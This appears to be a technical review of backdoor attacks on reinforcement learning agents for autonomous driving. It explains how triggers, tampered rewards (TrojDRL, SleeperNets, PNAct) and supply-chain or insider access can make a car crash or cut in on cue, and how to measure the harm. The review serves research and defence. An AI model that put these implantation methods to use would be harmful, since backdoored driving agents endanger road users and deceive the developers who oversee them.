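# Backdoor Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents That Plan and Decide in Autonomous Driving

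## What a backdoor in a learned driving agent is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and learns to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have used it to train agents that drive simulated cars, deciding when to change lane, when to brake and how closely to follow. Such an agent can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that somebody planted by tampering with its training or with the finished network. The car drives normally until a chosen trigger appears, and then it may run into the vehicle ahead, brake for no reason or start a traffic jam.

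In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents, using agents that played Atari games. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a car meant to smooth out congestion in a traffic simulator. Simulation is still the norm in the field. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of attacks and defences by Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), found that work on driving was largely confined to simulators.

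### Where the agent sits in the car

An automated car turns sensor data into motion through a chain of software called the driving stack. Perception finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the camera, radar and laser data, and localization works out where the car is. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning decides what the car should do, and control converts that decision into steering, throttle and braking.

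Planning covers decisions on different scales. Route planning chooses the roads to the destination. Behavioural planning determines how to respond to nearby traffic, such as whether to overtake a lorry or stay behind it. Motion planning then works out the path and speed for the manoeuvre. A learned agent can do one or more of these jobs.

A learned agent can also be end-to-end, mapping raw sensor data directly to driving commands, so that perception, planning and control no longer have clear borders between them. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reported that industry-grade systems were still overwhelmingly modular, because engineers find separate modules easier to debug and can hard-code safety rules into them, and that end-to-end designs were used only for demonstrations. That description is now dated, as Demontis and colleagues already describe a shift toward end-to-end learning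 in their survey.

### A highway agent, and the vocabulary it needs

Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, trained an agent to drive along a simulated four-lane highway among forty other vehicles. The car the agent drives is called the ego vehicle.

The *state* is the true traffic situation, meaning the position, speed and heading of every vehicle. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent. Here it consists of the ego vehicle's own position, speed and heading, and the same quantities for up to six vehicles ahead, measured relative to the ego vehicle. Any other vehicles are part of the state but missing from the observation. An *action* is one of five choices (move left, move right, speed up, slow down, carry on), which a conventional controller turns into steering and throttle.

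After each action comes a *reward*, a weighted sum of three terms:

r = 1.2 × collision + 0.4 × speed + 0.4 × headway

The collision term is −1 if the car has crashed and 0 otherwise. The speed term rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30. The headway term is the logarithm of the ratio of the gap to the car in front to the distance the ego vehicle covers in 1.2 seconds, so it is positive when the gap is longer than that distance and negative when it is shorter. At 25 metres per second, the headway term is zero when the gap is 30 metres. At the same speed, the agent's total reward per step is about 0.36 with a 45-metre gap (taking the logarithm as natural) and slightly negative with a 15-metre gap.

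What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. An agent that earned 0.36 at every step forever would have a return of 3.6. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Yu and Liu's agent estimates Q for each of its five actions and takes the one with the highest value. If it speeds up toward a slower car, it gains a little reward immediately through the speed term but loses more over the following steps through the headway term, and Q includes both effects.

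An attacker creates a backdoor by making the wrong action have the highest Q-value in one kind of situation, while leaving the ranking of actions unchanged everywhere else.

### The parts of a backdoor

An attacker creates a backdoor in a learned driving agent by tampering with it before deployment. The agent then behaves like an honestly trained one unless a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. When it does, the agent responds harmfully, often with one particular *target action*.

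Triggers come in two kinds. An observation trigger changes what the agent receives without changing the world around it. Kiourti and colleagues, for example, stamped a patch of three by three pixels into the corner of the game image. An environment trigger is a real situation that the sensors record accurately. Wang and colleagues used particular combinations of vehicle positions and speeds, which an attacker brings about by driving near the victim.

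The formal definitions differ in ways that matter later. Wang and colleagues state theirs in terms of outputs. On triggers, the backdoored model must very rarely stray from the attacker's chosen output by more than a small tolerance; on all other inputs, it must very rarely stray from the output of the original, benign model. Kiourti and colleagues work with expected total reward instead. Write π for a clean policy and π′ for the backdoored one, E for the environment without the trigger and E′ for the environment with it. They then require that

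- |R(π, E) − R(π′, E)| is small, so the backdoored agent does about as well as a clean one in normal operation;
- R(π, E) − R(π′, E′) is as large as possible, so the trigger does real damage;
- |R(π, E) − R(π, E′)| is small, so a clean agent ignores the trigger.

The last condition matches neither of the two that Wang and colleagues set. It requires the failure to come from the tampering. Otherwise, anything that disrupts every agent of this type would count as a trigger.

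The condition is easy to meet with a coloured patch but harder with an environment trigger, because a car that cuts in and brakes will also lower a clean agent's return somewhat. The sensible fix is to compare the backdoored and clean agents in the same triggered traffic and attribute only the difference to the backdoor. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem because its model assumes that a trigger is redundant information with no influence on what the environment does next, which is true of a patch but not of a lorry changing lanes.

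Guo and colleagues also separate harm from lost reward. They study safe reinforcement learning, where the agent receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for unsafe acts, and has to keep the total cost under a limit. Their backdoor leaves the reward intact but drives the cost over the limit. For example, a backdoored car could arrive on time but pass everyone much too closely. An operator who monitored only the reward would not notice the attack, even while the trigger was active.

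### Two measures, and what they leave out

Studies report two numbers, one of which is *clean performance*, or how well the backdoored agent drives when no trigger is present. Yu and Liu express it as the relative difference between the backdoored agent's reward and a normal agent's, |(R_backdoored − R_normal) / R_normal|. Wang and colleagues report that their backdoors reduce cumulative reward in ordinary driving by at most 1%.

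A small figure here is less reassuring than it looks, because an average over many uneventful kilometres can hide a change that shows up once in a thousand episodes. A developer checking whether the agent was still safe would also ask for its crash rate in rare situations.

The other number, the *attack success rate*, is the share of triggered trials in which the intended bad outcome occurs, and each study defines that outcome differently. Yu and Liu count a success when the car crashes within a set number of steps after the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues count how often the agent takes the target action while the trigger is visible, and separately how many consecutive triggered frames pass before it loses a life in the game. These measures are not interchangeable, because an agent might accelerate every time it is triggered and still hit nothing if the road ahead is clear. Success rates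 from different papers should therefore not be ranked together, and for environment triggers a success rate means little without the crash rate of a clean agent in the same traffic.

### What a backdoor is not

Several other failures look much like a backdoor in how the agent behaves, but they differ in what somebody tampered with and when.

With an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters its input at the moment of use, usually by a small change computed to produce a wrong output. The weakness was already there, a by-product of honest training, and the attacker's work consists in finding it. With a backdoor he makes the weakness himself and can pick a trigger that suits him. Wang and colleagues stress this freedom: the same trigger works across inputs, whereas an adversarial perturbation typically has to fit the input at hand. (Typically, because universal perturbations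 that work across many states also exist, as Demontis and colleagues note.)

In adversarial driving, another driver exploits a weakness in the automated car's policy through movement alone, without altering the car's input. Demontis and colleagues describe work on two-player games in which an opponent learned to move in ways that stopped the victim from winning, although nobody had tampered with the victim's training. The road equivalent would be a driver who has discovered that a certain swerve confuses a certain make of automated car. A bystander could not distinguish this from an environment trigger, since in both cases a human drives oddly and the automated car responds badly. But a backdoor is planted during training, so replacing the car's policy with a cleanly trained one should remove the backdoor response, while a weakness nobody planted may well remain.

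Reward misspecification involves no attacker. The designers write a reward that fails to capture what they want, and the agent maximises it. For example, Yu and Liu's reward does not account for the gap the ego vehicle leaves to the car behind after a lane change. If their agent had learned to cut in sharply, the cause would be this omission, and the agent would cut in whenever that increased its reward. In AI safety, "reward hacking" usually means that an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, but Kiourti and colleagues use the phrase for an attacker who changes the rewards during training.

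Targeted poisoning also involves tampering with training, but Demontis and colleagues separate it from backdoors. Their example is a car that always leaves roundabouts wrongly and drives well everywhere else. The distinction is clear for observation triggers, such as a patch stamped onto the car's input, because a roundabout is a real part of the world. It is less clear for environment triggers, which are themselves traffic states. The difference is then one of degree, since a backdoor attacker wants a state that he can bring about at will and that ordinary driving seldom produces, whereas a car that failed at every roundabout would soon be detected.

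### A hard case: the pattern beside the track

Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) complicate the distinction somewhat in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*. They took an already trained policy for CarRacing, a simple game in which the agent steers a car round a track from a top-down view, and placed a flat rectangle with a grey pattern on the ground next to the road. While the rectangle was in view, the car drifted toward a place the attackers had picked in advance, such as off the road to the right.

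This attack resembles a backdoor in most ways, since the car drives well until a fixed object comes into view and then does what an attacker wants. But the researchers left the policy unchanged and computed the pattern to fit it. They first trained a second network to predict how the scene would change after each action. They then used that network to trace how every pixel of the rectangle would affect the car over the next 25 steps, and adjusted the pixels until the predicted path ended near the target. This required full knowledge of the policy.

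The pattern cut the reward collected over those 25 steps by 17.7% on a straight stretch and by about 32% on each of two bends. Random patterns of the same size had no effect on the straight or the left bend but cut the reward by 10.7% on the right bend. So the particular pattern mattered, though on the right bend a third of the loss came from having a busy rectangle there at all. The effect weakened when the researchers moved the object away from the track and partly out of view, and they acknowledge that the attack depends heavily on the object's size, position and pattern.

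This is a physical adversarial example, judging by what was tampered with and when, and Demontis and colleagues accordingly list it among attacks on an already trained agent. It also doesn't meet Kiourti and colleagues' third condition, that a clean policy should ignore the trigger, because the policy that fails here is clean.

The classification matters because the remedies differ. Retraining from trusted data with trusted software should remove a backdoor. If the attack is a roadside pattern instead, retraining would force its maker to compute a new one, but there is no reason to expect the new policy to lack such weaknesses. An investigator could not tell the two cases apart from the crash scene alone, and would need the training records or a clean policy to test in the same situation.

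### What access the attacker needs

All of this assumes that someone could tamper with the agent before it was deployed. Studies differ on how that could happen, and some of their assumptions are much more plausible for driving than others.

Outsourced training is the assumption that gives the attacker the most access. In Yu and Liu's version, the developer lacks computing power or a suitable simulator and hires a third party, who can then poison data, run the training process and rewrite rewards. Wang and colleagues similarly let the attacker retrain a benign model on a mixture of genuine and malicious examples and hand over the result. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) object in *Fox in the Henhouse* that someone with this much access would not need a backdoor. That is a fair objection if the attacker has broken into the developer's servers, but it is less convincing if the attacker is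 a contractor, who has legitimate access and loses it on delivery. A backdoor would let the contractor keep some control over the car afterwards.

A small firm or a university group might hand its training to a contractor, but large developers tend to keep theirs private. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) cites the private training set-up of Baidu's Apollo driving system as a reason to doubt attacks that depend on access to the training process. At such a company, the realistic attacker would be a dishonest employee rather than a dishonest contractor.

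Kiourti and colleagues also consider a weaker attacker who supplies only the training environment. He can change its observations and rewards but not the agent's actions, and the client may be watching. Such an attacker seems plausible in driving when a team trains with a simulator or scenario library that somebody else wrote.

Offline reinforcement learning learns from recorded driving without any new interaction, so a poisoned dataset is the natural worry. Yu and Liu point out that recordings are expensive to collect at scale, which gives developers a motive to buy or pool them. A supplier could edit the files before delivery. A more unusual attack would be to stage the trigger on public roads, in front of the recording cars, without editing any files. Anyone with a driving licence could try this, but they couldn't control the rewards the developer later attaches to the recordings, and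 they would probably struggle to poison enough data. Liu and colleagues corrupted 3% of the training data to reach a peak success rate above 90%, and no lone driver will account for 3% of a fleet's recordings. Kiourti and colleagues succeeded by poisoning only 0.025% of training states, but they controlled the rewards.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor after training. *TrojanTO* (2025) describes two scenarios. In one, an organisation downloads a backdoored pre-trained policy from a public platform. In the other, an employee with access to a company's weights secretly fine-tunes them on a small crafted dataset. Vyas and colleagues implant a backdoor by editing the weights directly, which takes no training data and only minutes of computing time. They demonstrated this on six Atari games, so it may not be as easy on a driving network. For driving, the insider scenario seems more plausible,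 because the download threatens only teams that start from public weights, and developers with private pipelines have less reason to use them.

Even a private pipeline imports public software, which may be the most believable route for a backdoor. Vyas and colleagues replaced the rollout buffer, the component that stores an agent's experience during training, with a malicious version. Every model trained with it picks up the backdoor, including one that the developer retrains from scratch as a precaution. The agents again played Atari, but this route is well documented outside reinforcement learning. Vyas and colleagues cite the torchtriton incident, in which a malicious package on a public index took the place of a genuine dependency of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

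Liu and colleagues describe another attack, which requires no access to the victim's data, rewards or weights. Agents often train alongside other agents, some of which come from third parties. The attacker supplies one of these training partners. It makes only legal moves, and it lets the victim win whenever the victim responds to a certain sequence of those moves in the way the attacker wants. Whether this threatens a driving agent depends on what controls the other cars in the simulator. In Yu and Liu's highway simulator, those cars follow fixed, hand-written rules, so there is no learned partner to corrupt. A simulator that used learned drivers from third parties would be vulnerable.

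## What it means for a triggered action to reduce long-term reward

The damage a triggered action does depends on what follows it, so the natural measure is the return. Harm here means the drop in return under the reward function that the car's designer wrote.

Suppose the trigger appears in state s and changes the agent's next k actions, after which the agent drives normally again. Write V(s) for the return it would have collected from s without the trigger. On average over the randomness of traffic, the harm is

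H = V(s) − (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ))

where sₖ is the state in which the altered actions leave the car. For a single altered action a, this reduces to V(s) − Q(s, a).

Under Yu and Liu's highway reward, for example, a car doing 30 metres per second with about 98 metres of clear road ahead receives 0.8 per step, half for speed and half for headway. With their discount factor of 0.9, driving like this indefinitely gives a return of 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. A crash that gives −1.2 and ends the episode therefore reduces the return by 9.2. A single slow step with a reward of 0.5 reduces it by only 0.3, to 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7, because the car then drives as before.

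| What the trigger causes | Return from that moment | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 0 |
| One slow step | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Ten slow steps | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Slow driving from then on | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| A crash ten steps later | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| An immediate crash | −1.2 | 9.2 |

The table also shows that, under this measure, a crash ten steps away is hardly worse than driving slowly forever, though any passenger would consider the crash much worse. Discounting helps an agent learn, but it does not reliably reflect how bad an accident is.

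For this reason, researchers often drop the discount when they evaluate an agent. *BAFFLE* (2022), a study of backdoors hidden in offline datasets, adds up the rewards over a whole drive. In its lane-keeping task, set in the driving simulator CARLA, a collision brings a negative reward and ends the drive. The best clean agent scored 440 and an agent trained to do as badly as possible scored −143, so any loss can be compared with the gap between these scores. Even without the discount, an early crash lowers the total more than a late one because the agent misses the rewards from more of the drive. A study of driving should therefore report the number of crashes as well as the return.

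### The reward in training and the reward on the road

The definition specifies the designer's reward because a backdoored agent may have learned from a different one. Once the trigger has appeared in training, Yu and Liu's attacker gives the agent a reward of 2.5 for a crash instead of the designer's penalty of 1.2, so crashing becomes the agent's best available result. The backdoored version of their best agent earned higher average rewards in training than the clean version, although its drives were shorter because it kept crashing.

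Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, break the link between reward and consequences altogether. In a triggered state, their tampered reward is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, minus the discounted value of the state that comes next. When they put this into the equation for the value of a state, the future terms cancel, leaving

V′(s) = π(a⁺ | s)

for every triggered state s, where a⁺ is the target action. The value under the tampered reward is just the probability that the agent picks the target action. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent always does so, whether the road ahead is empty or blocked. A high value here tells us nothing about harm.

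An attacker can also mislead an agent using the designer's own reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes only how the simulator carries out actions. If the triggered agent doesn't choose the target action, the simulator makes it move at random for several steps. If it does, the simulator carries out what the agent would have done without the trigger. The target action brings a higher return in training, but outside that simulator it has its ordinary effect. When the researchers moved a policy onto a small wheeled robot, the trigger made it accelerate into another robot at an intersection. Harm therefore has to be measured under the true reward and with the true consequences of each action.

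### Full success with little harm

Much of the literature does not measure harm. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the current standard objective as making the agent take a fixed target action, whatever the consequences. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) instead defines a backdoor by a significant loss of performance when the trigger is present, which is closer to what a road user cares about.

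The two objectives can rank attacks in opposite orders. In the example above, a trigger that produces one slow step every time has a success rate of 100% and an expected harm of 0.3. A trigger that works only 10% of the time, but causes an immediate crash when it does, has an expected harm of 0.92, about three times as high.

*SleeperNets* reports a 100% attack success rate on all six of its tasks, including a highway task in which the agent should move left to make room for a joining vehicle. Rathbun and colleagues chose merging right as the target action because doing so at the wrong moment could easily cause a collision. However, they measured success by recording a normal drive, adding the trigger to every observation, and calculating how likely the agent was to pick the target action. The agent never carried out a triggered merge in this test, so the 100% is not based on any observed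 crashes. The return they report for this task, 99.0% of a clean agent's, comes from driving without the trigger.

In another of their tasks, the agent traded Bitcoin, and the target action was to bet everything on a fall in the price. The attack again succeeded every time. But the researchers point out that the agent could reverse the trade the next day, so it risked only one day's price change.

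They also suspect that the danger of merging right made the highway task the hardest for older attacks. Their version of TrojDRL, the attack by Kiourti and colleagues, had a success rate of 57.2% on that task and 97.5% on Bitcoin. If they are right, a high success rate may be partly due to a target action that reduces the agent's reward only slightly.

### How long the misbehaviour lasts

Yu and Liu distinguish backdoors that change the agent's actions only while the trigger is present from those that change its behaviour persistently. In their attack, the attacker chooses in advance how long the effect lasts. The attacker applies the tampered reward for a fixed number of steps after the trigger and then restores the normal one, which limits how much of the training experience the attack poisons.

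A brief misbehaviour can cause lasting harm. A single wrong steering action can put a car into a barrier, while a hundred slow steps may only make it late. When the loss builds up gradually, discounting greatly reduces how much the later steps of a lasting takeover count. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten steps account for about 65% of the discounted harm from slowing down permanently. Without discounting, the harm would keep growing for as long as the drive continued.

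The loss in long-term reward also depends on how long the trigger stays visible at a time. *BAFFLE* compares a trigger that appears for one step at regular intervals with one that stays visible for consecutive steps. In an example with 1,000 steps, both can occupy 50 of them. An agent without memory could correct its steering between the isolated appearances, but not during 50 triggered steps in a row.

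### A brief trigger with a lasting effect

An agent with memory can keep misbehaving after the trigger has gone. *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with an agent that crosses a simple grid with holes in it and sees only the three-by-three window of squares around it. The agent's user wants it to reach a square at the top right, but the attacker wants it to go to the top left. Its policy is an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next.

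The researchers trained the agent in normal episodes, where the user's reward applied throughout, and in episodes where a coloured patch appeared in its view for one step at a random time and the attacker's reward applied from then on. The agent received 1 for reaching the correct destination, −1 for falling into a hole or otherwise failing, and 0 until the episode ended. A triggered agent therefore earned 1 for arriving at the top left, although the user's reward for that arrival is −1, the same as for falling into a hole.

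Yang and colleagues trained a clean agent and a backdoored one on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes, and ran 1,000 trials for each test. In the training set-up without the trigger, the two agents reached the user's destination in 94.8% and 93.4% of trials, but the paper doesn't make clear which figure belongs to which agent. On a 19-by-19 grid with 19 holes, the backdoored agent reached the user's destination in 96.2% of trials without the trigger and the attacker's in 99.4% with it. On a 7-by-7 grid with 7 holes, the attack succeeded in only 54.9% of trials. The researchers suggest this was because the trigger appeared before the network's internal state had settled.

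Yang and colleagues traced the lasting effect to a few memory cells, whose values shifted when the trigger appeared and stayed that way. By changing such values by hand, they could switch the agent from one destination to the other without affecting its ability to avoid holes. So the trigger had changed the agent's goal but not its skill. A car with this kind of backdoor could keep driving competently but toward the wrong goal, and a recording of the last few seconds before an accident might not contain the trigger. Yang and colleagues suggest that a single frame of sensor data could permanently change a car's behaviour, but their evidence comes from a grid world.

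The backdoor also caused failures when nobody triggered it. On an empty 23 by 23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's destination in all 1,000 untriggered trials, but these amount to a single failure because every run on an empty grid is identical. On a 27 by 27 grid with 27 holes, where the holes varied between trials, it reached the user's destination in only 79.5% of untriggered trials, compared with 99.8% for the clean agent. Both grids were larger than those used in training, so a buyer who tested clean performance only on the training set-up would have missed the problem.

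### When the reward goes up

In safe reinforcement learning, a trigger can do harm while raising the return. Guo and colleagues tested PNAct on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The trigger was a particular arrangement of vases around the robot. The agent learned to imitate a safe policy when the trigger was absent and an unsafe one, trained on reward alone, when it was present.

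In one setting, a backdoored car averaged a reward of 16.1 and a cost of 23.2 in normal episodes. With the trigger, the reward rose to 22.4 and the cost to 47.8. Measured by return alone, the attack improves performance, because the car reaches its goals more efficiently by driving through the hazards.

One way to repair the measure is to report how far the cost exceeds the designer's limit, which here is 22.8. Another is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward. The trigger adds 6.3 to the reward and 24.6 to the cost, so it does net harm if a unit of cost is worth more than about 0.26 units of reward. This second method makes less sense when the designer has set a limit, because a limit means that no gain in reward justifies exceeding it.

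Guo and colleagues call an attack effective if the average cost with the trigger exceeds both the limit and the average cost without the trigger. They call it stealthy if the untriggered cost stays within the limit and the trigger does not lower the reward. The attack met both criteria in 40 of the 45 combinations of robot, safe training method and trigger frequency. The five failures all occurred when the trigger appeared in only about one of every 20 or 25 training episodes.

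A pass can mean very little, though. In one passing case, the average cost rose from 24.99 without the trigger to 25.78 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance because the reported spread across episodes was around 30 in both conditions.

Clean agents also sometimes exceeded the limit. A robot trained with one safe training method and no backdoor had an average cost of 31.4 when the vases stood in the trigger arrangement. Backdoored robots based on the same method averaged between 38.3 and 55.2, which exceeds the limit by 13 to 30 but the clean robot's average by only 7 to 24.

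### Harm to others, and crashes that happen anyway

Some harm appears in neither the reward nor the cost. Yu and Liu's reward penalises a crash only if the ego vehicle is in it. A backdoored car that brakes hard briefly and then recovers might lose 0.3 in reward, as in the slow-step example, while two cars behind it collide. The congestion attack by Wang and colleagues also makes the car slow down, but that car's task was to smooth traffic, so causing a jam counts as failure. The same braking can therefore seem trivial or serious depending on what the designer chose to reward. Adding other drivers to the reward would help, but someone would still have to choose the weights, so it is safer to count other vehicles' collisions and delays separately.

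Counting crashes can also mislead, because an agent that drives poorly will crash even without a trigger. In Yu and Liu's roundabout tests, one backdoored agent had an attack success rate of 31%, yet it crashed in 36% of drives with no trigger. Subtracting one rate from the other would not give the backdoor's effect, because the 31% covers only a fixed period after the trigger, while the 36% covers whole drives. A fair baseline would be the same agent's crash rate without the trigger over a period of the same length.

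The return needs a baseline for the same reason. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) reports the reward under the trigger and two other measures of driving. But one of the three agents it tests, trained by behavioural cloning (copying the actions in recorded driving), performed poorly at every level of difficulty even in benign conditions. A low triggered reward for that agent is weak evidence of a working backdoor, because its reward was already low.

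## How a backdoor is trained into a reinforcement learning agent

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels. If every stop sign with a yellow sticker is labeled "speed limit", the network learns to classify stop signs with that sticker as speed limit signs. A reinforcement learning agent uses the rewards that followed its actions to learn which action brings the most reward, so an attacker has no labels to change.

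The attacker has to make the target action rewarding for the agent, which is difficult for several reasons. The agent must try the action while the trigger is present to learn that it is rewarded, but an agent that can already drive moderately well seldom takes actions that lead to a crash. The agent also accounts for future rewards, so an immediate reward may not offset the action's later penalties. Finally, the agent's value estimate for each state depends partly on the states that tend to follow it, so tampering with the reward in a triggered state also changes the estimates for the ordinary states just before it. This can worsen the agent's performance when the trigger is absent.

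### TrojDRL

In TrojDRL, an attack by Kiourti and colleagues, the attacker intercepts the data passing between the agent and its environment during training and adds a patch to the game image at regular intervals. The attacker's next step depends on their access.

A strong attacker runs the training and can overwrite the agent's actions. The attacker forces the agent to take the target action in half of the states stamped with the trigger, with a reward of 1, and some other action in the other half, with a reward of −1. This way, the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to choose the target action by chance.

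Half of the stamped states bring a reward of −1 because of how the agent learns. Kiourti and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The agent reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic's estimate. If every stamped state brought a reward of 1, the critic's estimate would rise to 1, and the target action would no longer have any advantage. When half of them bring −1, the estimate is about 0, ignoring future rewards, so the target action has a positive advantage.

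A weak attacker controls only the environment. The attacker stamps a patch on the image, then gives the agent a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for any other. In an untargeted version of the attack, the attacker replaces the agent's action in every stamped state with one chosen at random and rewards that action. The agent then learns to act at random when it sees the patch. Kiourti and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that starts steering randomly.

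They tested the attacks on six Atari games. The targeted attacks worked with 0.025% of states poisoned, but the untargeted attack needed more. In Breakout, where the player loses a life by missing the ball, they showed the patch from a random moment onward and counted the frames until the agent lost a life. A normal agent lasted 723 frames on average. The agents with a targeted backdoor lasted 24 frames with a strong attacker and 26 with a weak one, and the agent with the untargeted backdoor lasted 20. Controlling the agent's actions therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage in this game. Without the patch, the three backdoored agents lasted between 621 and 741 frames, about as long as a normal one.

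Those results date from 2019, and later groups have reported very different success rates for the same attack. When Vyas and colleagues ran TrojDRL on Breakout, the agent took the target action only 26.9% of the time under the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues reported a 99.8% success rate for the weak version in the same game. The two groups measured success differently, and their experiments probably differed in many other ways, so a published success rate depends on the experimental set-up as well as the attack.

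### When a fixed reward is large enough

Breakout forgives many wrong moves, but a road may not. Take the car from the earlier example, for which safe driving is worth 8 at a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose that the target action crashes it at once. The attacker pays a reward of 1 for crashing. The episode then ends, so crashing is worth exactly 1. A safe action brings a fine of 1, but the car drives on afterwards:

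−1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2

The agent will accept the fine and keep driving safely.

More generally, suppose the attacker pays c for the target action and fines the agent c for any other. Write F_target for the value of the state that follows the target action, and F_safe for the value of the state that follows the best alternative. The agent prefers the target action when c + γF_target is greater than −c + γF_safe, which means

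c > γ(F_safe − F_target) / 2

For the immediate crash, F_target is 0 and F_safe is 8, so c must exceed 3.6. For a single slow step, the future return is the same either way, so any positive c is enough. The threshold also rises steeply with the discount factor. At 0.99, F_safe for the same driving is 80, and c must exceed 39.6 for the agent to prefer crashing. Small fixed rewards can therefore teach an agent harmless misbehavior, but not the actions that would make a backdoor dangerous.

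The experiments by Rathbun and colleagues fit this pattern. In their Bitcoin trading task, where mistakes do little harm, TrojDRL succeeded 93.3% of the time with c at only 0.05. In the highway merging task, it succeeded 17.3% of the time with c at 30 and needed c at 40 to reach the 57.2% mentioned earlier. Raising c also lowered the highway agent's return without the trigger from 95.3% of a clean agent's to 91.4%. The comparison between the two tasks is rough because their natural rewards may differ in scale.

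Rathbun and colleagues also prove that no fixed c works in every task. In one of their counterexamples, an agent that refuses the target action receives −c once, but the episode continues and it receives c at every later step because the trigger keeps reappearing. With a discount factor of 0.9, refusing is worth −c + 9c = 8c, while the target action ends the episode and is worth c. Raising c scales both values equally, so refusing remains the better choice.

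That matters less on a road where triggers are rare. If they appeared in 0.5% of states, the later bonuses would raise the threshold in the car example only from 3.6 to about 3.7. In the other counterexample, which concerns clean performance, an agent learns to take a slow route because a longer trip offers more chances of a bonus. This requires a discount factor above one minus the poisoning rate, or 0.995 when the rate is 0.5%. Many driving agents, including the one in our example, use a lower discount factor.

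### How SleeperNets cancels the future

SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose instead, uses the tampered reward described earlier, which cancels whatever the agent stands to gain or lose later. With 1[a = a⁺] equal to 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and V(s′) for the value of the next state under the tampered rewards, the reward in a triggered state is

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

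In the car example, a crash has no next state, so it is worth 1. A safe action earns 0 − 0.9 × 8 = −7.2 immediately and 7.2 from the driving that follows, for a total of 0, so the agent now prefers to crash.

This creates a new problem for the attacker, because a triggered state is now worth at most 1 where the same state without the trigger is worth 8. The agent would come to see the ordinary states that led there as bad and might change its normal driving to avoid them. The attacker therefore also corrects the reward for any step from an untriggered state into a triggered one:

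r′ = r − γV(s′) + γV(s′ without the trigger)

In the example, this adds −0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.3 to the reward for the preceding step, which is the amount the trigger took away. The designer's reward is unchanged for all other steps.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, with these rewards, a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. In the untriggered states, it is optimal if and only if it would also be optimal without the attack. A learning algorithm that finds an optimal policy will therefore produce an agent that takes the target action whenever the trigger is present and otherwise drives as well as possible.

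The proofs require strong assumptions. A triggered state must never occur in the clean environment, since the same state would otherwise have two different rewards. Each triggered state must correspond to exactly one untriggered state. The attacker must know the value of every state under the agent's current policy. Training must also reach an optimum, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

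The first assumption is the most restrictive for driving because it excludes any trigger that could arise in ordinary traffic. Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to work even with such triggers if triggered states are rare enough in clean training. But they tested only artificial triggers, such as a checkerboard in the image or a sensor reading that the environment could not produce.

In practice, the attacker has to estimate the values. He lets the agent finish an episode, picks some steps at random, and adds up the discounted rewards that followed each one. He can also raise the first term of the reward from 1 to c (with −c for the wrong action) and give the future-value term less weight or drop it.

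The highway merging task shows how much that term contributes. The agent sees four stacked greyscale images of the road, and the attacker may poison 0.5% of its observations. With c at 10, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time with the full term and 83.5% without it. With c at 5, the rates were 33.5% and 28.5%. The 33.5% rate had a standard deviation of 57.7 percentage points across three training runs, which is what one complete success and two failures would produce.

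SleeperNets succeeded even without the future-value term when c was 30 or 40, while TrojDRL did much worse with rewards of the same size. The cancellation central to the theory therefore cannot fully explain SleeperNets' lead in this task. The correction to the preceding step may have helped. Rathbun and colleagues attribute much of the lead to when the attacker tampers.

### Tampering during an episode or afterwards

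A TrojDRL attacker works while the episode is running, so he must decide at each step whether to show the trigger without knowing what will happen next. When the agent responds to the trigger, the attacker rewards or punishes that response. Any action he forces takes place in the simulator, so the car may crash there, and a client watching the training could notice.

A SleeperNets attacker waits. The agent drives a normal episode, and he edits the stored record before the agent learns from it. By then he knows how the episode turned out, which is how he can estimate the value of each state. Nothing unusual happens in the simulator itself. (Poisoning an offline dataset, which a later section covers, is editing of the same kind, except that the agent gathers no new experience.)

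Rathbun and colleagues argue that both approaches need the same access, because an intruder on the training machine can reach both the live and the stored data. This argument also holds for a contractor who runs the training, but less clearly for someone who only supplies the simulator. That supplier controls the observations and rewards the simulator sends out, but has no obvious way to change them once the agent has stored them.

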